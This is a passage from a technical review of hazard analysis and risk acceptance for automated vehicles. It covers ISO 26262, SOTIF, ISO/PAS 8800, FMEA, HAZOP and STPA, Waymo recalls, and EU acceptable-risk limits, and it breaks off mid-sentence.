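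Salay and colleagues analysed the first edition of ISO 26262. The second, from 2018, is still current, and a third is in preparation. The draft of the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, entered a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, is also due for revision. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives the title of Part 3's successor as "Product development at the item level". The draft hardware part still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope, so the third edition will probably leave perception errors that occur without a fault to other standards.

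### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. The current edition (ISO, 2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition is the circumstance that activates the insufficiency. The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a motorway sign for a vehicle ahead. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

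For the pedestrian between the vans, the triggering condition might be low sun shining into the camera. The camera cannot handle the contrast, which is a performance insufficiency, so the pedestrian is missing from the world model and the car fails to brake. If the lidar would normally have detected the pedestrian, the camera's weakness is a "multiple-point" insufficiency, which is dangerous only in combination with another one.

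Engineers can respond by improving the sensor, restricting the function (for example, by ruling out driving towards a low sun) or handing control to a human. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a Level 2 system.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but covers them in a separate standard because they need different measures. Werling and colleagues consider this separation a burden at Level 3, where engineers have to protect the same components against both faults and insufficiencies, so BMW's framework uses a single hazard analysis.

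### A hazard with no ASIL

ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 rate hazards differently, so ISO 21448 can require further work on a hazard that ISO 26262 leaves to ordinary quality management (QM). Abbaspour and colleagues, safety engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that developers wrongly assume QM-rated components are harmless. One of their examples is a Level 2 feature that allows hands-off driving on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the perception software places it on the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

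The hazard in this example is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. Despite the low exposure rating, ISO 21448 requires the engineers to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. In the example, they add a requirement that several different kinds of sensing confirm where the car is.

The case shows that a QM rating can hide a hazard, but not how dangerous the hazard is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit without estimating it. The argument matters most for systems with a supervising driver, whose presence lowers the controllability rating. Under ISO 26262, a hazard rated S3 and C3 gets at least ASIL A, even at E1, the rating table's lowest exposure class. Such a hazard needs no ASIL only if the situation is rare enough to fall into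 a further class, E0, where Werling and colleagues put the falling tree.

### Scenarios nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios are easier to deal with. For example, a team can place a dummy pedestrian between two vans, wait for low sun, and repeat the test until the car brakes reliably. Because the team cannot write a test for a scenario it has not thought of, it has to look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving long distances, varying simulations at random, and monitoring vehicles after release. Once the team discovers one, it becomes a known scenario that they can work on.

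The search is slow if there are many rare triggering conditions. Suppose 1,000 conditions would each make a detector miss a pedestrian, and each arises once in a million hours of driving. Together they cause a miss about every 1,000 hours. A test fleet that drives 100,000 hours will encounter about 95 of these conditions. Even if the engineers fix all 95, 905 remain, and the car still misses a pedestrian about every 1,100 hours. After a million hours of testing, about 368 would remain, enough to cause a miss about every 2,700 hours.

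Werling and colleagues know of no method that is sure to find every hazardous scenario, even for a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams. They combine structured descriptions of traffic with data collected on the road, which makes them less likely to miss one. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on monitoring vehicles in use. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the next edition was still a working draft in July 2026.

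### ISO/PAS 8800 and the missing step

ISO/PAS 8800, the document on machine learning, dates from 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it as covering the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements through data collection, training and testing to monitoring on the road. If engineers change the model, they must approve it again before it returns to use.

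Most of what it adds concerns data. Engineers must be able to trace requirements in both directions between the safety of the AI component and the dataset. For example, if a detector has to find pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, the team has to specify how many such pedestrians the recordings should contain and in what light, and then check that they do. Werling and colleagues note that, unlike ISO 26262, the current version recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

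Their main criticism is that none of the three documents explains how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its components. ISO 26262 has no means of handling perception errors that remain after development. ISO 21448 recommends this breakdown for Level 3 and above, but is vague about the method and only mentions the statistical techniques needed. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from component error rates that engineers have supposedly already derived under the other two. A perception team could therefore follow all three documents and still not know what rate of missed pedestrians is acceptable for its detector.

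Werling and colleagues have a reason to stress the gap, since they propose their own framework to close it, but an example from Abbaspour and colleagues supports them. For the software that checks whether the car is on a motorway, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in 10 hours. For the whole vehicle, they give an example limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, 10 hours of driving is 1,000 km, so the software may be wrong 1,000 times as often as the limit allows undesired events. This may be acceptable, since most wrong classifications probably don't cause an undesired event, but they do not calculate what share does. They propose to test the system and tighten the requirements until the measured risk falls below the limit.

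### Failures in the training process

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method in which engineers list the ways each part of a product or step of a process can fail, then work out the effects. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, applies it to the process that produces a machine-learning model.

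They divide the process into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing how the finished model performs in use, and list typical failures and remedies for each. If data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season. If the test recordings are not independent of the training recordings, the score will overstate the model's performance. A model that keeps learning on the road can turn into an untested version, so they recommend switching this learning off.

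To decide which failures to tackle first, the team gives each one a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Teams commonly score each factor from 1 to 10, with a high detection score for failures that are hard to notice. Suppose a dataset contains too few people in winter coats, and the team scores this 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 8 for detection. Multiplying the scores gives 360. An automatic check of how well the data cover each season might reduce the detection score to 2 and the product to 90.

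These numbers are useful only for prioritising the work. The scores are judgements on arbitrary scales, so a drop from 360 to 90 does not mean that the detector will injure a quarter as many people. Schmitt and colleagues have not yet shown that the method leads to a better model, and they say that a proof of concept is still needed.

### Guide words for perception errors

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts look for deviations in what flows through a system. Chemical engineers developed the method for pipework, to ask what happens if there is no flow, or more or less than intended. Hawkins names HAZOP and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as the two most common hazard analysis methods for automated driving. Brainstorming and checklists, which ISO 26262 suggests, are less suited to the number and variety of traffic situations.

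Molloy and McDermid reinterpreted the guide words for perception, where the flow consists of information about the surroundings. Some of them apply to the pedestrian between the vans as follows:

| Guide word | What perception reports | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| Late | A pedestrian, but only from 5 m away | The car brakes but cannot stop in time |
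| Other than (wrong class) | A post | The planner expects the object to stay where it is |
| Reverse | A pedestrian walking back to the kerb | The planner expects the path to clear |
| Intermittent | A pedestrian in some frames but not in others | The prediction of where the pedestrian will go becomes unreliable |
| As well as | A second pedestrian who does not exist | The car may brake needlessly |

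For each row, analysts then record the traffic situation, the likely causes and, where necessary, a safety requirement. A requirement for the "late" row could set the distance by which the system must report a pedestrian.

Two of these deviations occurred in the Tempe crash. Molloy and McDermid class the identification of the victim, Elaine Herzberg, as "late" because it came only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's software had repeatedly changed its classification of her in the preceding seconds, which they class as "intermittent". With each change, it discarded the record of her movement, and at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes instead of crossing the road. The changing labels might have done less damage if the software had kept that record. Analysts therefore need to know how the rest of the system uses a perception output before they can judge whether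 a deviation is hazardous. Some deviations are not hazardous, such as one Molloy and McDermid show in which a Tesla display presents a cloud formation as a crossing truck, an error that would probably disappear as the car drove on.

A completed table still needs checking. Overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead makes a car brake too late, and underestimating it makes the car brake too early. Molloy and McDermid's analysis of emergency braking reverses these effects, although their table for cruise control has them right.

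HAZOP tables also grow quickly. Hawkins cites a study that applied seven guide words to 24 functions of a lane-centring system and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. HAZOP does not estimate how often any of them would occur. Molloy and McDermid analyse one type of sensor at a time and leave failures that affect several types at once to later work. Their guide words also apply only to the perception system's output, so the analysis would not uncover a planner that fails to stop despite receiving a correct description of the street.

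## Finding unsafe decisions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A car can detect a pedestrian in time to stop and still hit them if its planner decides not to stop. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such unsafe decisions during development, including those caused by perception errors.

STPA is based on the idea that accidents can happen without anything breaking. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in the leg sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. Following those requirements, the software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 m above the surface.

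Engineers use fault trees and FMEA to look for failures, whereas Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a matter of control. Someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, for example because a sensor is broken or a requirement is missing.

### Losses, hazards and the control loop

An STPA analysis begins with the losses that people want to prevent, such as death, injury or damage to a vehicle. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Two are enough for the car driving past the parked vans at 30 km/h:

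- H1: The car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.
- H2: The car slows too sharply for the vehicle behind to stop.

In the ISO 26262 analysis, failing to brake was itself the hazard, whereas in STPA it is a decision that can lead to H1. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing something like "brake failure" as a hazard, because naming a component so early makes it easy to overlook other causes.

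Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the car must always have enough room to stop for a pedestrian, which depends on its speed as well as its braking. On the dry road assumed earlier, the car needs 8.5 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it will hit someone who steps out 6 m ahead even if perception works perfectly. From 20 km/h it needs only 4.7 m. An analyst who looked only at detection errors might not consider whether the car should slow down before it reaches the vans.

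The second step is to draw the control loops. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes a basic loop in which a controller issues commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. The feedback updates a process model, which contains the controller's beliefs about the current situation and how it can change. A control algorithm chooses commands based on those beliefs.

In the pedestrian example, the planner is the controller, "brake" is the control action, and the sensors provide feedback. The process model is the world model from perception, plus other information such as how slippery the road is. Accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, as Thomas noted in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2013).

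In a second loop above the planner, the company that runs the cars decides where and in what weather they may drive. Its feedback includes weather reports and information from the fleet.

### Four kinds of unsafe braking

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would cause a hazard. A command can be missing when the car needs it, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or of the wrong duration. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, converts these unsafe control actions into requirements by stating what the controller "shall" or "shall not" do. The results for "brake" might look like this:

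| Kind | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake when a pedestrian is about to enter the car's path (H1) | The planner shall brake when a pedestrian is about to enter the car's path |
| Given wrongly | The planner brakes hard when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind (H2) | The planner shall not brake hard when the path is clear and another vehicle is close behind |
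| Badly timed | The planner brakes only when the pedestrian is already nearer than the stopping distance (H1) | The planner shall brake while the remaining distance is still enough to stop on the actual road surface |
| Wrong duration | The planner releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the path (H1) | The planner shall keep braking until the car has stopped, and hold it there until the path is clear |

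Each entry has to include the circumstances because no command is safe or unsafe by itself.

### Tracing each decision to its causes

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. For the missing brake command, one scenario is that low sun blinds the camera and the pedestrian is missing from the world model. A HAZOP of the perception output would find this too. In another scenario, the world model correctly shows a pedestrian at the kerb, but the prediction module wrongly predicts that she will wait. In a third, the prediction is right, but the planner gives too much weight to a smooth ride. A better camera would help only in the first case. The second might lead to a requirement to slow down whenever someone at the kerb could reach the car's path before the car has passed. The third might lead to a rule that comfort never outweighs avoiding a likely collision.

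A false alarm, such as mistaking a pedestrian on a poster for a real one, can make the car brake hard needlessly. This is more dangerous if the car has no information about the vehicle behind it. The analyst could therefore require the car to track following vehicles, so that it can brake more gently when a doubtful object is still far away.

Late braking can result from a wrong assumption about the road. Suppose perception reports the pedestrian's position perfectly, but the planner assumes a dry road and begins its response at 10.5 m, the required distance calculated earlier for that surface. The road is actually as slippery as Feifel and colleagues assumed, so braking from 30 km/h takes 12 m. The car travels 4.2 m before the brakes act, which leaves 6.3 m, and it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h even though every detection score for the encounter would be perfect. A possible requirement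 is that the planner shall assume a slippery road unless it has evidence of good grip. It would then have to respond at about 18 m, including the same 2 m margin.

The brakes may come off too soon if the pedestrian walks behind an obstacle and the software deletes her from the world model. A requirement could be to keep a hidden pedestrian in the model until the sensors show that the space is empty. Waymo has had problems of both sorts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a later recall that followed a collision in which a police officer directing one of the cars was briefly hidden from it.

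The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the planner gives the right command but the car does not carry it out, for instance because the message reaches the brakes late. ISO 26262 already covers many of these scenarios.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep to drive through but continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

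Waymo recalled the driving software on 3,791 vehicles because of a defect. According to the recall filing, on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

A detection score would not have revealed this. Suppose a test contains 100 deeply flooded lanes and the detector finds 98 of them, for a recall of 98%. If the planner responds to deep water by slowing down and driving on, the car enters the water all 100 times. Raising recall to 100% would only make the car enter the other two lanes more slowly.

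The planner-based scores described earlier also miss this problem. The planner drives into the water whether it receives the true surroundings or the detected ones, so the detector gets a perfect score. A closed-loop simulation could reveal the problem, but only if someone had included deep water and counted entering it as a failure.

In STPA terms, the hazard is that the car enters water it cannot safely drive through. The unsafe control action is of the first kind, because the planner did not command a stop when the lane ahead might be impassable. An analyst who treats "brake" as the command might classify it as the fourth kind, because the car slowed down but did not brake for long enough. Both classifications lead to the same requirement, that the car shall stop before a flooded lane, or avoid it, unless it has established that the water is shallow enough.

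The filing does not state a cause, and several are possible. The world model may have included the water but estimated its depth wrongly. The depth may have been unknown, with a rule that treated low speed as a sufficient precaution. The planner may also have avoided stopping because stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision. This would fit the defect, which concerns higher-speed roads, but nothing in the filing confirms it.

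Waymo first changed the loop above the planner. From 20 April, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood, while it worked on a final remedy.

During a storm in Atlanta the following month, an empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The decision to keep cars off the road therefore came too late, which is the third kind of unsafe control action, at least partly because feedback was late.

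A journalist riding in another car that day got stuck three times. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she describes the car driving into one flooded road at normal speed, whereas the car in the recall slowed down. Her car may not have detected the water, or may have judged it harmless, and a passenger cannot tell which. If it did not detect the water, a planner that always stops for floods would not have helped, and Waymo would have to improve perception as well. A later Waymo filing on motorway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists both kinds of cause, failing to recognise the zone and wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards.

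### Extending the analysis to data and training

An ordinary control diagram shows an end-to-end model as a single controller, so it offers little explanation if the model fails to brake. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu et al., 2025) divides the model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to the model's development as well as its driving.

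They tried this on a Level 3 function for motorways that follows a navigation route, and published 14 unsafe control actions as examples. One from each of their five stages is shown here:

| Stage | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | The training scenarios leave out the strong contrasts of light at tunnel entrances and exits |
| Data preparation | The software does not resolve conflicts between sensors at high speed |
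| Training | The training objective puts efficient cruising ahead of safe merging |
| Verification | The checking software overlooks conflicting paths in dense, fast traffic |
| Deployment | The system does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its operational design domain |

They then traced some of these to causes. For example, the trained model may be poor at detecting small objects on the motorway, such as lost cargo, because the training data contain too few of them, the labels are poor, or the network cannot pick out the features of small moving objects. The resulting requirements are a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard, and a change to the network. For the pedestrian between the vans, an analyst using the same reasoning would ask who decides how many half-hidden people the training data contain, and how that person would learn that there are too few.

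Kou and colleagues say that an STPA confined to the vehicle's operation would miss most of their 14 examples. This is plausible, since many of the examples concern work done before the vehicle drives, but the team did not carry out an ordinary STPA for comparison. Leveson and Thomas already count development processes among the means of controlling safety, so an analyst could include data collection without a new framework. UniSTPA's main contribution is probably a ready-made diagram that reminds engineers to do so. The framework overlaps considerably with the ML FMEA from Torc Robotics, which also goes through the training process step by step.

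UniSTPA also needs a model with recognisable internal modules, so Kou and colleagues exclude end-to-end models that turn sensor data into steering and braking without such modules. They also designed monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path, but did not report testing whether these prevent the hazards they found.

### Policies learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. It learns a policy, which maps each observation to an action. An analyst may have no identifiable command, such as "avoid the obstacle", to examine.

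Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *RL-STPA* by dividing the task into phases and testing the policy in each one. They applied the method to a simulated delivery drone and split its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then wrote unsafe control actions for a whole phase. For obstacle avoidance, these were failing to avoid an obstacle, trying to avoid one that isn't there, and acting too late or too weakly.

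Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the flight conditions to find out when unsafe decisions happen. In flights around a single tree, the drone always succeeded in calm air and in a breeze of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate was 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With three trees clustered together and no wind, its success rate was 90%. They attribute the failures at 9 m/s mainly to avoiding actions that were too weak or too strong. They classed these actions as having the wrong duration, although an analyst could equally have classed them as commands given wrongly.

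All 20 calm-air flights counted as successes, yet the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m that the safety requirement allowed. An engineer who looked only at the 100% success rate would have missed this hazard. Similarly, a car could complete every test without hitting a pedestrian but regularly come within a few centimetres of one.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. That limit looks too high, because the policy failed in 5% of the flights at that wind speed, and a car that failed to avoid one pedestrian in 20 would be unusable. They then added windy stages to the training, along with a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but do not report whether the drone improved. It is also unclear whether the method would work for a car in city traffic, because a drive is harder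 to divide into phases than a delivery flight and has many more conditions to vary.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, HAZOP and forms of FMEA. They say that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, as well as many more, and took much less time and money.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a more modest result for an automatic braking system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 found by both. Nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA, so a team using either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 distinct hazards. One entry in the FMEA, an attacker impersonating a measuring device,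 has no counterpart in the STPA results. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods deliver similar results.

The counts are less precise than they look. Some STPA hazards were broad enough to correspond to two FMEA hazards each. Many entries, such as a missing signal from the vehicle's sensors, are causes within a component rather than hazards by Leveson and Thomas's definition. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system, so a long list does not show that an analysis was thorough.

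The study also has little bearing on learned perception, because Sulaman and colleagues assumed a simple object detection system. For missing or wrong detections, both analyses list causes such as software defects, failed devices and communication errors. Neither lists the case where the camera works but the system misses a pedestrian in low sun. STPA can include such a cause, but the analyst still has to think of it.

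In *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system* (2022), Xia, Xi and colleagues analysed adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, using both STPA and a combination of HAZOP, the ISO 26262 risk assessment and fault trees. They concluded that STPA covered a wider range, including interactions between components and human decision errors. Leveson and Thomas also say STPA is good at finding these kinds of cause. However, Kou and colleagues disagree with Leveson and Thomas about cost, rating STPA as expensive and both FMEA and fault trees as cheap.

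For teams working on automatic braking, this evidence supports adding STPA to their other methods, but not replacing FMEA with it.

### Analysts, completeness and probabilities

Critics object that the results depend too much on who does the analysis. In the braking study, a single researcher carried out the STPA, and another might have produced a different list. Defenders of the method reply by making its steps more formal. An unsafe control action already has a fixed form that names the controller, the command and the circumstances. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a similar structure for scenarios, partly to help new analysts who get stuck. Sulaman and colleagues also hypothesise that STPA helps people with limited experience find the catastrophic hazards. Several teams could test these replies by analysing the same vehicle independently and comparing their lists.

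It is also impossible to prove that an STPA analysis has found everything. Leveson and Thomas say that the accident model behind STPA omits no causes, and Thomas intends the formal scenarios to help reviewers check for gaps. But analysts still have to identify the specific causes themselves. The four kinds of unsafe control action prompt an analyst to ask when failing to stop would be dangerous, but the analyst needs experience, data or imagination to think of a flooded road. Senczyszyn and colleagues admit that their version cannot guarantee completeness either, since even systematic tests may miss rare cases. HAZOP and FMEA have the same limitation, so it is a reason to keep looking for new scenarios on the road rather than to prefer an older method.

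STPA's most serious limitation for setting error rates is that it produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random, so a calculated failure probability can be badly misleading. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had estimated that one type of cell failure would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

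This is a good argument against inventing a probability for an undiscovered design mistake, but it is weaker for a pedestrian detector. The software may always give the same output for the same image, but pedestrians, light and weather vary, so engineers can measure how often it misses someone in given conditions. They also need this figure, because no learned detector is reliable enough for a planner to always meet the requirement to brake for pedestrians who are about to enter the car's path. Engineers can use STPA to work out why the requirement exists and what could violate it, but they need another method to decide how many violations people should tolerate.

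## How much risk is acceptable

No automated car will brake for every pedestrian, so someone has to decide how often it may fail. A risk acceptance criterion is a stated limit on harm that a system must meet before a company may deploy it. The limit usually applies to injuries or deaths rather than detection errors. Statistics can inform the limit, but setting it remains a judgement about how much harm people should accept.

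### Five ways to set a limit

| Principle | Rule | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth | British safety regulators, for workplaces, railways and nuclear plants |
| Globally at least as good (GAMAB, from the French) | A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one | French railways |
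| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | A new system may add only a little to the lowest natural death rate | German railway engineers |
| Positive risk balance | The system must cause less harm on average than human driving in the same conditions | BMW and the German transport ministry |
| Careful and competent driver | The system must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human | The UK and the UN |

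Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company must make a safety improvement unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra radar costs £100 per car, and fitting it to 100,000 cars would prevent four deaths. The total cost is £10 million, or £2.5 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the radar costs slightly more than it is worth, but not grossly more, so the company has to fit it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets a limit that applies whatever the cost, which for a member of the public is a one in 10,000 risk of death per year.

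Under GAMAB, a new system can be worse in some respects if it is better overall. A robotaxi could have more rear-end collisions than an ordinary taxi as long as it made up for them by hitting fewer pedestrians. Choosing what to compare the new system with is difficult, because a robotaxi that is safer than a private car may still be more dangerous than the bus its passengers would otherwise have taken.

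MEM starts from the natural death rate of older children and young teenagers, which is the lowest of any age group at about two in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most 5% to this rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year. In a city of a million people, that allows ten deaths a year. If robotaxis kill one person every 10 million hours of driving and each drives 4,000 hours a year, a fleet of 10,000 would kill four people a year, which is within the limit. A fleet of 50,000 would kill 20 and exceed it. The other principles in the table would treat both fleets alike, because the cars in each are equally safe.

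Positive risk balance has been influential in Germany. Oboril and colleagues quote the transport ministry's position that licensing automated systems is justified only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

The careful-driver standard can apply to a single manoeuvre as well as to an average. British law already applies it to people, who commit careless driving if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. For the pedestrian between the parked vans, the test is whether such a driver would have slowed before reaching the vans or braked in time.

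### BMW's formula

Werling and colleagues write positive risk balance as an inequality:

k × (injury rate of the system) < (injury rate of human drivers)

Both rates are per hour of driving, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The inequality must hold separately for three levels of injury, each of which includes all worse outcomes. In their example, accident statistics show 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of human driving. The last column below uses k = 2.

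| Injury level | Injuries in a billion hours | Human rate per 10 million hours | Limit for the system if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or worse | 750 + 140 + 10 = 900 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Severe or fatal | 140 + 10 = 150 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Fatal | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Werling and colleagues work out the middle row, 1.5 injuries per ten million hours. They caution that they chose their example figures to explain the method, sacrificing some realism, so readers should not take them as BMW's actual limits.

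Having three levels prevents a company from offsetting deaths with a large drop in minor injuries. Suppose a system causes 300 injuries of any kind in a billion hours, of which 60 are severe or fatal and 8 are fatal. Doubling the first two figures gives 600 and 120, which are below the human totals of 900 and 150. But doubling the deaths gives 16, which is above the human total of 10, so the system fails even though it causes fewer deaths than human drivers do.

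BMW's comparison leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the automated car cannot prevent. This is reasonable if engineers remove the same kind of collision from the human figures. If a third of the 150 severe or fatal injuries came from crashes that the human driver could not have prevented either, the fair baseline is 100 injuries, or one per ten million hours. Using all 150 would make the limit 50% too lenient.

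### Which human drivers, and on which roads

The choice of human baseline can change the limit more than the safety factor does. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, start from a human driver who has a severe accident every 100,000 hours. They suggest that an automated vehicle should be 10 to 100 times better, with one collision every 1 million to 10 million hours. In BMW's example, human drivers cause one severe or fatal injury every 6.7 million hours, a rate about 67 times lower than Oboril and colleagues' human rate. A car that was 10 times better than Oboril and colleagues' human driver might therefore be several times worse than BMW's. The two figures measure slightly different things, and BMW's is illustrative, but a multiple of human performance means little unless the company also states the human rate.

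One reason for such gaps is that human drivers are much safer in some conditions than in others. Werling and colleagues note that restricting a system to easier conditions reduces its risk but can also lower the acceptable limit, because people crash less there too. Suppose half of the 150 severe or fatal injuries happened in the 20% of driving hours that were dark or wet. A system that drives only in dry daylight should be compared with the other 75 injuries, which happened in 800 million hours, a rate of 0.94 per ten million hours. Using the overall rate of 1.5 would make the system look safer relative to human drivers than it is.

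The average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If they account for 10% of the hours and half of the injuries, the remaining drivers cause 75 injuries in 900 million hours, or 0.83 per ten million hours. An automated car that causes 1.2 injuries per ten million hours is safer than the average driver but considerably more dangerous than a sober, attentive one.

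Crash statistics rarely allow this calculation directly. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, points out that aggregate accident data do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest. Fatal crashes are an especially poor guide because the people involved are not typical drivers. The guidance suggests that manufacturers could set a more ambitious limit to compensate.

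Another solution is to simulate the attentive driver. Waymo's researchers modeled a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict ahead. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2022) put this model into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. A system that avoided half would have done much better than the real drivers, who avoided none, but worse than the model. The comparison comes from Waymo's own simulations and depends on how quickly the company assumes an attentive person reacts.

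Reporting practices distort the comparison too. In a report for NHTSA, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, Blincoe and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 32% of injury crashes in the US never reach the police. If police files contain 100 injury crashes by human drivers, the true number is then about 147. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, record nearly everything that happens to their cars. A fleet with 120 injury crashes over the same distance would therefore appear to have 20% more than human drivers, when it actually had about 18% fewer. Police nearly always record deaths, so death counts are much less prone to this problem, but deaths are so rare that a fleet takes a long time to provide useful evidence.

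### What the EU requires

The EU has come closest to publishing a number for acceptable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

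A footnote suggests that a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, "could be considered", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. Ciuffo and colleagues confirm that the figure is only an example. They would compare a robotaxi with a taxi, an automated shuttle with a bus, and a vehicle that runs between two freight hubs with a truck. They also allow for other units, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip.

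The indicative figure in the EU's footnote would be too loose a limit for some systems. The human drivers in BMW's traffic-jam example cause one death in 100 million hours. A traffic-jam system that just met the EU figure would cause ten times as many deaths per hour, and would not meet the regulation's definition of reasonable risk.

The figure still stands as of December 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, adding requirements for automated valet parking and changing several definitions, but it did not change the annex that contains the footnote. The amendment was meant to prepare for approving valet-parking vehicles in unlimited numbers. Until then, the EU had capped fully automated vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type a year.

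The 2022 regulation also sets limits for particular encounters, and these are not optional in the same way. In town, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car passing the parked vans at 30 km/h would therefore have to be going no faster than 10 km/h when it hit the person.

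A further rule covers a pedestrian who was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before stepping into the lane. The car must then avoid a collision if it was far enough away, and the regulation calculates the required time as

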